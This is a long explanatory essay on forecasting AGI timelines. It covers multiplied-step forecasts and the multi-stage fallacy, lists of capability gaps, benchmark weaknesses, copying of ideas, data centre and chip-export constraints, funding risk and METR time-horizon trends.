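For the first step, the two looked at tasks that should be much easier than AGI. Companies had spent around $100 billion on self-driving cars without replacing taxi drivers, and researchers had tried for a decade without getting a simulated worm with 302 neurons to crawl or eat. The second step is about practice that has to happen in order. An AI that adjusts after each attempt can't make its next hundred attempts at once, just as a chef who adjusts the recipe after every soufflé can't bake the next hundred together.

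The lowest number is for cost. They estimated that a human brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second, which would have cost about $1 million an hour on 2023 chips. They expected hardware to become at most about a hundred times more efficient within 15 years, so most of the remaining cost reduction had to come from AGI needing much less computation than a brain. The estimate depends on how much computation one thinks neurons do. Davidson's figure of 10²⁴ operations for 30 years of brain activity comes to about 10¹⁵ a second, which is at least 100,000 times lower. At that rate, the cost would already have been about $10 an hour or less.

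Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected the objection that any product of ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". They replied that their steps were generic and didn't assume a particular algorithm or design. They also said they had made the probabilities properly conditional. In a world on its way to AGI, for example, they assumed that companies would build chip factories and power plants far faster than today, but also that the risks of war and regulation would be higher. They invited readers to substitute their own numbers and predicted that few would get above 10%. That would take an average of about 79% per step, compared with 58% for their own list. (These are geometric means, the right kind of average for a product.)

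They didn't think AGI was impossible or even unlikely in the long run. The same framework made transformative AGI rather likely by 2100.

### How the steps look at the end of 2026

The cost step has changed most. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a simulated company network in all 12 attempts. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, the median run took about 15 hours and cost $168, or roughly $11 an hour.

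Astra's $11 an hour isn't quite the quantity in the forecast, because Astra is not AGI and the forecast's $25 was supposed to cover a share of the training costs and a robot body where the job needs one. But a system that does expert work at that price makes it hard to believe that human-level thinking on 2023 chips had to cost $1 million an hour, so a probability of 16% now looks far too low.

The learning step also looks easier, at least for work on a computer. Developers now train models on huge numbers of attempts in parallel, and the models have learned to prove famous theorems without decades of sequential practice. For physical skills, LeCun's point that nobody has built a car that can drive itself everywhere is still a reason for caution about both learning and robots.

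The 2023 forecast also assumed that AI wouldn't greatly speed up progress on hardware. That assumption is harder to defend now that AI can do more of the research. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's statement that Astra is the first model it has released to meet its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. However, the threshold is about software research, and the time it takes to build chip factories can still limit hardware progress even if AI writes excellent code.

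Deliberate slowdowns have begun, but they are small so far. Gould and Bostock estimate the delay from Anthropic's waiting periods at 37 days, which would hardly matter to a forecast for 2043.

If a forecaster gives the first three steps 90%, 80% and 70% and leaves the other seven unchanged, the product rises from 0.4% to about 5%. Even if all three were certain, it would be only 10%. So the evidence of 2026 can't bring this forecast close to 50% unless the forecaster also changes the probabilities of the later steps or rejects the method.

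### Steps that succeed or fail together

The later probabilities may be too low because success on one step is usually a good sign for the next. If a project has four steps left, each with an independent 50% chance of success, the chance that all four succeed is 0.5⁴, or about 6%.

Now suppose the forecaster says 50% because they don't know which of two worlds they live in. In the good world, AI research is going well and each step has a 90% chance. In the bad one, each has a 10% chance. The two worlds are equally likely, so every step considered alone still has a 50% chance, but:

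P(all four) = 0.5 × 0.9⁴ + 0.5 × 0.1⁴ ≈ 33%

Conditional probabilities give the same answer. Success on the first step makes the good world much more likely, which raises the chance of success on the second to 82%. If each step succeeds, the chance rises to 89% for the third and 90% for the fourth, and 50% × 82% × 89% × 90% is also 33%. A forecaster who uses conditional probabilities therefore doesn't need a separate correction for correlation. One who considers each step by itself will multiply four 50% chances and get about 6%, which is too low by a factor of five.

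It is difficult to estimate the probability of the fifth step in a list while assuming that the first four have succeeded. By the time Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reach chip production, they have already assumed that AI can do human work for less than $25 an hour and that good robots are cheap. They gave the necessary expansion of chip production a 46% chance, partly because investors might be unsure of their returns. But in that world the returns would be about as certain as returns get, and AI engineers could help design the factories.

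Dates cause a similar problem. The two were pessimistic about fast learning partly because they expected the necessary hardware to arrive only shortly before 2043, too late for AI to learn at a human pace. But if every step succeeds by 2043, the early steps probably succeeded well before then, which leaves more time for the later ones.

Correlations between steps can also be negative. AGI could frighten a rival power into starting a war, so success on the technical steps should lower the probability of avoiding one. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders allowed for this, which means a critic can't simply raise every probability on their list.

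### Routes around a step

A step belongs in the product only if the project can't succeed without it. For instance, AI might never learn a trade faster than a person does, but thousands of copies could practise at once and share what they learn. A very capable AI might also manage with clumsy robots.

If a step succeeds with probability p, and the project has a chance r of finding a way around it when it fails, the probability of getting past the step is p + (1 − p) × r. With ten steps at 58% each, the product is about 0.4%. If each step also has a 50% chance of a way around it when it fails, the probability of getting past each one rises to 79% and the product to about 9%.

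Strength in one area can also make up for weakness in another. Better algorithms reduce the number of chips that AGI needs, and cheaper chips make inefficient algorithms affordable. Suppose success depends on the total of five independent quantities, each with errors symmetrical around its expected value. The total has a 50% chance of exceeding its expected value, but all five quantities exceed theirs only 3% of the time. A forecaster who requires all five to do so is setting a much stricter condition than the project has to meet. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders avoided this within their cost step by combining uncertainty about software and hardware.

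Wars and depressions mostly cause delays, so their effect depends on how much time is left. A five-year depression would push AGI past the deadline if it were otherwise due in 2041, but not if it were due in 2033. It would be better to add up the delays, as in the series calculation, and see how often the total runs past the deadline.

### Why long lists give low answers

Critics call the general mistake the multi-stage fallacy. A forecaster divides an event into many stages, gives each one a moderate probability that seems cautious, then multiplies them and trusts the tiny result. Few people are comfortable assigning 97% to a future event, even when the earlier stages have made it almost inevitable.

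The number of steps also depends partly on how the forecaster chooses to divide the project. If a forecaster splits a step with a 70% chance of success into two equally difficult parts, each part should get about 84%. A forecaster who instead estimates each part afresh at 70% lowers the chance of the whole step to 49% without learning anything new.

One check is to make the opposite list, of what must go wrong for AGI not to arrive. Every serious developer has to fail. If there are five and each has a 70% chance of failing, multiplication gives a 17% chance that they all fail and an 83% chance that at least one succeeds. This estimate is no more reliable than the 0.4% one, since it treats developers with similar methods as independent. But a forecaster who finds both lists persuasive has learned that their answer depends mostly on how they divide up the question.

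The multiplication is valid, and a long list of steps doesn't by itself make a low answer wrong. If all ten steps are necessary, a judge who gave AGI a 45% chance by 2043 was committed to an average probability of about 92% per step, given success on all the earlier steps. If that seems too high to the judge, the judge should lower the forecast.

The estimate also depends on how AGI is defined. An AGI that only has to do cognitive work doesn't need robots. Removing that step and the one requiring massive growth in production raises the estimate from 0.4% to 1.4%. An Automated Coder would need even fewer of the ten steps.

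### Steps nobody has listed

A short list makes the forecast too optimistic if it leaves out subproblems. If a forecaster lists three subproblems that must be solved in series, with an average wait of two years each, the estimated chance of finishing within six years is 58%. If there are really five such subproblems, the chance is 18%.

Second Thoughts' *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks* gives reasons to expect such omissions. People notice what AI does more easily than what it doesn't do, and some important skills have no good name and never appear on a to-do list. A programmer who finishes one part of a large project also understands the whole slightly better afterward. If a separate AI does each part and then forgets it, that understanding is lost, even though every item on the list is done.

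The writer compares two projects from their own career. Three people built the first version of what became Google Docs in about four months, fixing problems as they arose and keeping the whole system in their heads. The second, the log-analysis company Scalyr, took about 100 person-years. It needed skills the first had hardly required, such as spotting a pattern in a month of failures and finding one change that would prevent them all. Someone who had seen only the smaller project wouldn't have known to put those skills on the list.

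In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland recalled the early intuitions of Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario AI 2027. When work on the scenario began, AI already seemed to Kokotajlo to be very good at most things except long tasks with many steps, so the main remaining subproblem was training it for those.

### Adding up gaps in months

The group's published forecast, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), had a longer list. It estimated when a developer would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that could do any coding task the developer's best engineer could do, but much faster and more cheaply. This is a stricter milestone than the Automated Coder. The developer must be able to use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many AI coders as it has human research engineers, each working 30 times as fast as its best engineer.

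Their "benchmarks and gaps" method starts from RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research tasks with automatic scoring. They first forecast when AI would score about as well as the best human could in eight hours, and a curve fitted to past scores put this in 2026. They then listed what such an AI would still be missing in a real job and estimated the months needed for each gap at the 2024 rate of progress. Two forecasters from the company FutureSearch did the same. The table gives the median estimates in months:

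| What the AI still has to manage | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that take a person about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Very large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Vague instructions and no ready-made tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| The developer's own specialised work | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Much higher speed and lower cost | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
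| Anything not listed | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of the medians | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

Each milestone includes all the earlier ones, so the AI has to reach them in order. A difficult gap therefore adds months instead of counting as a failure, which avoids one weakness of the ten-step forecast. The last gap allows for omissions, though nobody can say whether three months or fifteen is right for things they haven't thought of.

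Many of the other numbers were also rough. For vague instructions, Lifland guessed that removing automatic scoring from RE-Bench would set AI back by 1 to 18 months of progress. He multiplied this by 2 to 10, because real work is much harder to judge than RE-Bench without its scores, and then by 10% to 50%, because AI would have made most of this progress by the time it passed the earlier milestones. The result was a median of 6 months, with an 80% chance of falling between 0.8 and 45 months.

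A range that lopsided has a mean of about 21 months, more than three times its median, so adding the medians understates the total. Lifland and Jurkovic instead simulated thousands of futures, drawing a random length for each gap and adding the lengths. They gave the gaps a correlation of 0.7, so a future with one long gap tended to have others. This correlation makes both very early and very late dates more likely.

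The simulation then shortened the wait to account for AI speeding up its own development, and subtracted the lead that developers' internal models have over their public ones. Lifland's median was December 2028, with an 80% range from December 2025 to beyond 2050. Jurkovic's median was 2027 and FutureSearch's was 2032. In May 2025 Lifland moved his median to March 2030, mostly because he had improved how the model handled diminishing returns to research. According to *Superhuman coding in AI 2027*, the FutureSearch forecasters roughly agreed with the others about RE-Bench, so most of the difference in their forecasts came from their estimates of the gaps.

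*Comments on AI 2027* includes a critic's objection that this way of forecasting AI has a bad record, because people discover more gaps once AI has passed the ones they listed. For example, some people once thought that a machine would need general intelligence to play chess well. The paper replies that earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from superhuman coding or AGI, though it accepts that the history is a warning. This reply is fair for coding, where the last items on the list are close to the actual job, but weaker for AGI.

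In June 2025 the pseudonymous blogger titotal published a long critique of the model. *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines* admits a few mistakes and rejects most of the criticisms, though the forecasters accepted that they should perhaps have left RE-Bench out of the model.

By mid-2026 they were forecasting the Automated Coder by weighting and combining three methods. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) also estimates that actual progress has been about 70% to 90% as fast as in AI 2027. In that scenario, AI fully automates coding in early 2027, about two years after publication. At the measured pace, that would happen between mid-2027 and early 2028, well before Lifland's revised median of 2030. The list of gaps therefore probably left out little that matters for coding, and it may have been too long.

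### Counting capabilities instead of months

In 2025, Ege Erdil, a former Epoch AI researcher who co-founded the start-up Mechanize, forecast a much later date. He argued that AI had gained only a few major capabilities over the previous decade, such as playing games, using language and reasoning, and that each had taken an enormous increase in computing power. Several more were still missing, including staying coherent over long tasks. Since computing power couldn't keep growing so fast for long, he expected full automation of remote work to take decades.

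The argument depends on whether the missing capabilities have to be developed one after another. Suppose six are left and each takes three years on average. They would take 18 years in sequence, but about seven if developers can work on all six at once.

Later results count against the slower version. On the hacking test, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run lasted 15 hours, and it had to find its own way through a network with no planted route, so AI has made real progress on long tasks in about a year and a half. But hacking favours AI, since it is easy to tell whether a break-in has worked. Erdil's more general point, that AI can have some superb abilities and still lack others, has held up better.

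### Finding the weaknesses that remain

Now that models do well on hard tests, researchers look for missing abilities by collecting easy questions that models get wrong. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) began with failures that people had shared on social media. They sorted a trial set of 500 questions into 23 separate abilities and wrote new questions for each.

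A new question qualified only if at least one of five leading models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. It also had to be easy to explain, easy for ordinary people to answer, and surprising for a strong model to get wrong. One question shows a photograph of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front are not steaming. The final exam has 544 questions covering 20 abilities, arranged in groups of four close variants.

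The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants. Consistency matters for long tasks because the probabilities of getting each step right multiply, as they do in a conjunctive forecast. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors and no chance to correct them, completes 20 steps without a mistake only 54% of the time.

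Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less with perception than with text, so perception may be a subproblem that better reasoning won't solve. *HumanSightBench* (2026) found something similar in a larger test of vision. Before the researchers added GPT-6 Astra, all eight models had failed 16% of its 2,876 questions on every attempt, including 62% of the counting questions. When models from different companies all fail on the same questions, a forecaster should treat the weakness as shared by the projects.

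Studying failures can also shorten a list of subproblems. In *TuringSpace* (2026), models had to solve interactive puzzles on a screen, some of which required them to mentally rotate, fold or cut an object. Misreading the picture caused 35 of the 63 failures on those puzzles, which a forecaster might otherwise have attributed to a separate subproblem of mental rotation. Across all the puzzles, perception errors caused 57% of failures, and the most common error was about depth. Better vision might therefore remove several apparent gaps at once.

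These tests can't show how often models fail in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one model had already got wrong. The exam also has only single-turn questions, so it wouldn't test the skills that Scalyr needed. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant progress on the exam over the previous six months. Until December 15, the public can submit new everyday questions that models still get wrong. If most of the entries are again about counting and perception, the list of elementary weaknesses is probably nearly complete. Many failures of a new kind would suggest that forecasters are still leaving some out.

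## Dependence on outside researchers, suppliers and funders

Several steps on Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's list, such as building more chip factories and power plants, are mostly outside an AI developer's control. A forecast should give a project a lower chance of success if it needs outside contributions, but a higher one if outsiders might do work that the project could otherwise do itself.

A project can't start training a model until it has chips, a building to put them in and electricity, so each extra thing it needs can only delay the start. If the chips arrive in March, the building is ready in June and the power comes in September, training starts in September.

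A project that lacks an idea may invent it, read about it in a paper or work out how a rival did it. The project gets the idea from whichever source is first, so an extra source can bring that date forward but cannot delay it. For example, if its own researchers would have needed until September but someone publishes the idea in March, the project has it in March.

### Copying a missing idea

Suppose a project needs one more idea, and its researchers have a hazard rate of 5% a year for finding it. The chance that they find it within five years is:

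1 − e^(−0.05 × 5) ≈ 22%

Now suppose the rest of the field finds the idea at a rate of 20% a year, and the project can copy it after a year's lag. Statisticians call these competing hazards, because whichever event comes first ends the wait. Only discoveries that others make in the first four years reach the project in time, so the chance becomes:

1 − e^(−(0.05 × 5 + 0.20 × 4)) = 1 − e^(−1.05) ≈ 65%

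About two-thirds of the 65% comes from other people's work. An observer who looked only at the project's own research would have estimated 22%.

| Time needed to copy the idea | Chance that the project has it within five years |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 70% |
| 1 year | 65% |
| 2 years | 57% |
| 3 years | 48% |
| Copying is impossible | 22% |

Shared difficulty lowers the estimate, as it does for teams working in parallel. If the two rates are equally likely to be both 1.8 times as high or both one-fifth as high, their averages are still 5% and 20%, but the estimate falls from 65% to 52%.

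Copying also helps the project's rivals. The field's 20% could come from four rivals that each find the idea at a rate of 5% a year and can copy the other developers. Each of the five developers then has a 65% chance of having the idea within five years, and on average 3.2 of them will have it, compared with 1.1 if nobody could copy. But with or without copying, the chance that at least one of them finds it is 71%, and any particular developer's chance of finding it first is 14%. Easy copying should therefore raise the forecast probability that a named project succeeds, but hardly change the probability that it succeeds first.

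### How the transformer spread

A forecast for OpenAI made in 2016 would have had to account for the transformer, an architecture that eight researchers at Google published in June 2017. A year later OpenAI released its first GPT model, which used the transformer, and in 2022 it released ChatGPT before Google had a comparable public chatbot. By 2023 all eight researchers had left Google, several of them to start AI companies.

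The one-year lag may be a poor guide to the next such idea, since leading developers now publish less. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, for example, left out the model's architecture and training method. Rivals can still hire people who know the unpublished methods, or use distillation, training a model on a more capable model's answers. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, Anthropic linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models to suspected distillation by Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI.

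Moonshot denies that distillation explains the performance of its Kimi K3 model and credits changes to the architecture. Whatever the cause, K3 cut China's lag behind the United States from months to weeks, according to an American analyst quoted in The Korea Times' *Kimi K3 developer suspends new subscriptions amid compute constraints* (2026).

Distillation has since become harder. A person familiar with Z.AI told Reuters that the company's next flagship was late partly because of better safeguards against it. Another source said Moonshot has begun distilling from Google's and Meta's models instead. The time needed to copy therefore depends partly on how well the leaders protect their models, and a forecaster shouldn't treat it as fixed.

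Knowing who usually finds the important ideas would help, but the data is poor. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) catalogues advances in pretraining by looking at open models, so it misses any advances that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind keep secret. Developers are also more likely to cite their own colleagues' work. *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits* (2025) shows companies leading research on language models at first and universities such as Tsinghua publishing more by 2024. This could equally mean that universities have become more inventive or that companies have stopped publishing.

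The number of papers is a bad measure of the hazard rate. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), most scale-independent advances improved training efficiency by a factor of less than 1.5, and only a handful nearly doubled it or did better. Rare changes of architecture interrupted long periods of small improvements.

### Ideas without computing power

A project gains little from copying an idea it can't afford to use. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It used their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, to separate the effects of computing power, advances shared by the whole field, techniques specific to one developer, and everything else.

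Over the period, shared advances had the same effect as a 7.5-fold increase in computing power, while the computing power behind the best models grew about 5,000-fold. In the researchers' model, ten times the computing power multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2, so the shared advances doubled those odds and the growth in computing power multiplied them by about 19. Computing power accounted for 80% to 90% of the best models' performance.

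The study did find that some proprietary techniques work. Some developers got up to 61 times as much out of their computing power as others, though these gains were mainly in smaller models. This suggests that a project with good ideas but few chips can make an excellent small model and still fall behind at the frontier.

These results are weaker evidence about the missing idea that critics of present architectures have in mind. The transformer was already five years old when the data began, so the study measured refinements of a single approach. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* also suggests that a new architecture's advantage can depend on scale. Earlier work had estimated ten years of algorithmic progress at a factor of about 22,000, but this paper found that the gain for small training runs could be only about 20. A small laboratory might therefore copy a new architecture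 and gain little from it, even if a developer with a large computing budget uses it to make a breakthrough.

### Volunteer and academic projects

OpenCog, an open-source AGI project that Ben Goertzel and others started in 2008, relied heavily on volunteers and academics. A roadmap from the early 2010s scheduled human-level AGI for around 2020. The project missed that target, and its developers have since started over with a redesigned system called OpenCog Hyperon.

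Roadmaps that depend on volunteers are risky because volunteers are free to leave. Suppose a project needs 100 person-years of work and its volunteers provide ten in the first year. At that rate it would finish in ten years, but if their contribution shrinks by a fifth every year, the total (10 + 8 + 6.4 + …) never exceeds 50 and the project never finishes. An observer should therefore check how many contributors remain after a few years before relying on the project's own dates.

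The failure of an underfunded project is also weak evidence against its approach. In the earlier example of an easy problem, ten years of failure by a fully staffed team would reduce the probability that an approach is valid from 30% to about 0.3%. If volunteers supplied only 2% of that effort, ten years of failure would reduce it only to 28%. OpenCog's missed date is strong evidence about its schedule but much weaker evidence about whether its design could work.

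Two surveys have tried to count AGI projects systematically. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) found 45, and *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) found 72 active ones. The second survey found many projects that the first had missed, so the increase doesn't show how fast the field grew. Fitzgerald and colleagues call their own count a lower bound.

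These 72 projects make a poor reference class because they had very little in common, and a count gives a few volunteers the same weight as Google DeepMind. The surveys are more useful for finding unusual approaches that a forecast might otherwise leave out.

Most academics can no longer build frontier models themselves. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) cites estimates that 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into industry and that companies made all ten of the largest models of 2023. Universities still produce ideas and train researchers, and any developer can draw on both. This raises the field's hazard rate but doesn't make the universities themselves likely to succeed.

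### Data centers and power

The project's physical inputs are harder to replace. In September 2026, Anthropic's head of computing, Tom Brown, called computing power "very clearly the bottleneck for all of our progress", Muppidi and Huang report in *Future in motion*. He blamed a shortage of electricity and labour.

Many data centers are late. In February 2026 the research firm Sightline Climate warned that up to half of the projects due worldwide that year could be delayed. According to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026), as much as 11 gigawatts of the year's planned capacity showed no sign of construction, although building usually takes 12 to 18 months. The data center company QTS, one of the few to publish the status of its projects, had announced nearly 5 gigawatts since January 2024. Latitude Media reports that about a quarter of that capacity was still under construction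 after it should have opened.

Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* describes satellite images that show signs of delay at about 40% of American sites, including projects for Microsoft and OpenAI that seemed likely to open more than three months late. The companies denied the delays. MEED's *Big Tech struggles to deliver data centre promises* reports that OpenAI and its partners have also stopped planned data centers in Britain and Norway and decided not to expand their main site in Texas.

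By October, analysts at Bernstein considered only about 35% of planned American data centre projects credible, while Goldman Sachs expected about 50% of planned capacity to be built in the near term. Hindustan Times' *America's $10 trillion AI data centre boom faces delays* reports that more than 1,000 American communities had tried to ban or restrict such projects that year. In New Mexico, regulators blocked a gas pipeline meant to power an Oracle site. The Week's *Data centers* also mentions shortages of workers and gas turbines, and a columnist's warning that companies spending billions to secure computer memory could end up with more chips than they have room to run.

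These percentages don't apply directly to a leading developer. First-time builders account for almost half of the American pipeline, and many of their plans were probably never realistic. The largest AI data centers go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

A developer can also order more than it needs. Suppose it has contracts for ten data centers, each with an even chance of opening on time. If its next model requires one particular site, it has a 50% chance of starting on schedule. That chance is 83% if the model requires any four of the ten, and 38% if it requires any six. A nationwide shortage of turbines would delay many sites at once and make the spare contracts less useful.

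Even a large delay in getting new computing capacity may only slow a project's growth. Muppidi and Huang report that Anthropic expected to have more than 3.5 gigawatts of computing power in 2026 and aimed to double that in 2027. If half the added capacity came late, the company would have about 5.25 gigawatts in 2027 instead of 7, which is 50% more than the year before.

### Permission to use chips

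A government can cut off access to computing power that already exists. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent such chips in other countries. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 is meant to stop companies from getting around the restrictions through data centers in third countries, according to the Commerce Department's export control agency (BIS 2026).

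The rule requires a licence for advanced chips that a data center uses to provide companies headquartered in China with computing power above a threshold. The threshold equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, far fewer than a frontier training run needs. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centers that function as one count together, so an operator can't stay under the threshold by dividing a customer's work among them.

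Moonshot is especially exposed because it rents its training compute and prefers overseas providers. It released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. At that pace, its next major model would arrive in January 2027, but a person familiar with its operations told Reuters that K4 might instead arrive around mid-2027. If Moonshot loses all overseas access, it expects the time between releases to grow from the usual six months to at least twelve.

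If an observer thinks Moonshot is three major releases away from some milestone, a wait of a year and a half would become at least three years. But that longer wait assumes Moonshot loses all access to overseas computing, which isn't certain. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) notes that some operators already serving Chinese companies have until February 17, 2027 to get permission to continue, and that the agency will judge each case separately. (SI, for super intelligence, is the US government's new name for AI.) If the observer sees a 40% chance of total loss of access, with 12 months between releases, and a 60% chance of no change, with 6 months between them, the average interval is 0.4 × 12 + 0.6 × 6, or 8.4 months. Better protection against distillation has also slowed Moonshot, so a late K4 wouldn't by itself show that the chip rule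 worked.

A project may later be able to replace an outside contribution it needs today. Moonshot is looking for capacity in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. Other Chinese developers, including Z.AI and DeepSeek, have already worked with Huawei to build systems around its chips. Z.AI says a new design lets its 750-billion-parameter GLM-5.4 match models about three or four times as large.

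These replacements probably won't come in time to prevent a delay. Paul Triolo, a technology consultant, told VOA that China's chip industry still struggles to supply enough computing power for training. He expects it to become clear in 2027 whether Chinese hardware can support long training runs. If it can, American permission will probably affect mainly when Chinese projects succeed. If it can't, permission may determine whether they can keep competing.

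### Money

Anthropic's stock-market filings show unusually clearly what a frontier project has promised to pay. The November 10 version lists $900.9 billion in purchase and lease commitments through 2045, mostly for computing. Of this, $70.7 billion is due in the twelve months after September 2026 and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

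The company had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, almost twice the first year's bill. The following years are harder, because the commitments average about $117 billion a year between October 2027 and the end of 2030. Revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, or $68 billion a year, so it has to grow by about 70% to equal these payments. That looks manageable for a company whose revenue had just grown by 47% in one quarter, but it would be difficult if demand for AI stopped growing.

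Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026) reports that $213.8 billion of a slightly earlier total could be cancelled or depended on conditions such as financing, sites and official approval. The $895 billion figure therefore overstates both the computing power Anthropic is sure to get and the amount it is certain to owe. But Anthropic must pay for its Google, Amazon and Microsoft capacity whether or not it uses it.

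Two of these suppliers, Google and Amazon, also invest in Anthropic and compete with it. If its models fell behind, Google might prefer to keep more of its chips for itself, although the contracts limit how quickly it could do so.

Investors became more cautious in the autumn. Shares in CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power, lost almost 25% in one week of October, and several data center companies delayed or shelved plans to go public. Anthropic still sold about $81 billion of shares on November 19, in what the Associated Press called the biggest stock-market debut ever. A developer can have plenty of money while the smaller companies building its data centers run out, so a forecaster should consider the finances of both.

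Losing funding is another competing hazard, but it works against the project. Suppose a project has a 10% annual hazard rate for success and a 10% annual hazard rate for losing its funding, which would end it. Its chance of success within five years is 32%, compared with 39% without the funding risk. Its chance of ever succeeding is 10/(10 + 10), or 50%, instead of close to 100%. So funding risk has little effect on a short-term forecast but can halve a long-term one.

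A shortage of money could also hurt the research before it threatens the company. The Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at least 66% of Anthropic's spending on computing in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use. If investors stopped paying for this, the company could move chips from research to serving paying customers, which might keep it in business while slowing its progress towards AGI.

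### How an investor changes the search

Taking an investor's money can also change which approaches a project tries. Wu extends the model of valid and flawed approaches to a founder who needs an investor. Both want success as soon as possible, but the investor can't observe how the founder divides the work between old and new approaches. The founder receives only a share of the reward but bears the full cost of coming up with a new approach, including creative effort that no contract can measure.

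A founder who owns half of the project gains half as much from each new approach but pays the full cost of developing it. This has the same effect on the founder's choices as doubling the cost, so the founder tries fewer approaches and spends too long on each.

The earlier example shows the size of the effect. If everyone knows that the problem is easy and the other numbers stay the same, applying Wu's condition for the best plan to the founder's share gives:

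| Founder's share of the reward | Time spent on each approach | Average wait for success |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.7 years | 10.5 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 12.7 years |
| 25% | 6.6 years | 18.0 years |

The founder wouldn't begin with a share below about 18%. A larger share would bring success sooner but leave less for the investor, who therefore accepts some delay.

The investor can do better by changing the share over time. If everyone knows how hard the problem is, the best contract in the class Wu studies promises the founder a large share for early success and a smaller one later. This encourages the founder to try more approaches at the start, and those approaches remain available afterwards, so the benefit lasts even if none of them works immediately. But the investor has to commit to the whole schedule, because if the two negotiate a new share at every moment, they settle on a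 constant one.

When the difficulty is unknown, the investor has a reason to raise the founder's share after years of failure. By then the founder suspects that the problem is hard and hesitates to pay for another approach. The investor doesn't bear that cost and still wants the founder to try, so offering a higher share can be worthwhile. In one of Wu's examples, the founder's share falls at first, then rises as failure makes the problem look harder, and finally falls again.

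Outsiders can seldom see such contracts in detail, but a founder's stake in the company is often public. In the model, a founder with a small stake will probably stay with a failing architecture longer, so the forecast date should be later. Many founders of AI companies also want to build AGI for reasons other than money, so they may have more at stake than their shares. Wu's analysis also leaves out deadlines. If an investor threatens to withdraw funding after two years, the founder might change course sooner, or the project might end just before a slow but valid approach works.

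## Forecasting from measured trends in AI capability

In 2023 nobody could have listed all the subproblems developers still had to solve before an AI system could do a day's programming. Developers solved most of them without naming them, and AI's performance on measured tasks kept rising fairly steadily. A forecaster can therefore extrapolate from past performance to the level the project needs without listing the subproblems.

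Extrapolating a trend works if future obstacles are about as hard, relative to the effort available, as past ones, and if that effort keeps growing as it has. The trend then already accounts for subproblems nobody has thought of. It doesn't account for weaknesses the measurement can't detect, such as poor vision on a programming test, and a flawed approach could follow the trend for years before it stalls. The forecaster also has to decide which score would count as success, and people disagree about this more than about the slope of the trend.

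### METR's time horizon

The best-known trend is the growth of AI time horizons, a measure that Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. A model's time horizon is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

METR starts with tasks that a computer can score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest take a person a few seconds. One that takes about eight hours is to speed up a program for testing trading strategies. For most tasks, METR pays professionals to attempt them and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Each AI model then attempts every task six times, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

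P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs to do the task, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The model's chance of success is 50% when t equals h, so h is the time horizon. If h is 12 hours and b is 1, the model has an 80% chance on a 3-hour task and a 20% chance on a 48-hour one. Forecasters also use the 80% horizon, which is 3 hours in this example.

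The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the AI works on it, since AI agents usually finish several times faster than people. It also hides a lot of variation. METR originally put GPT-5's horizon at a little over two hours, but on tasks of about that length, GPT-5 always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

In January, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of several models using a larger set of 228 tasks. The table also includes METR's later estimate for Claude Opus 4.6.

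| Model | Released | Time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
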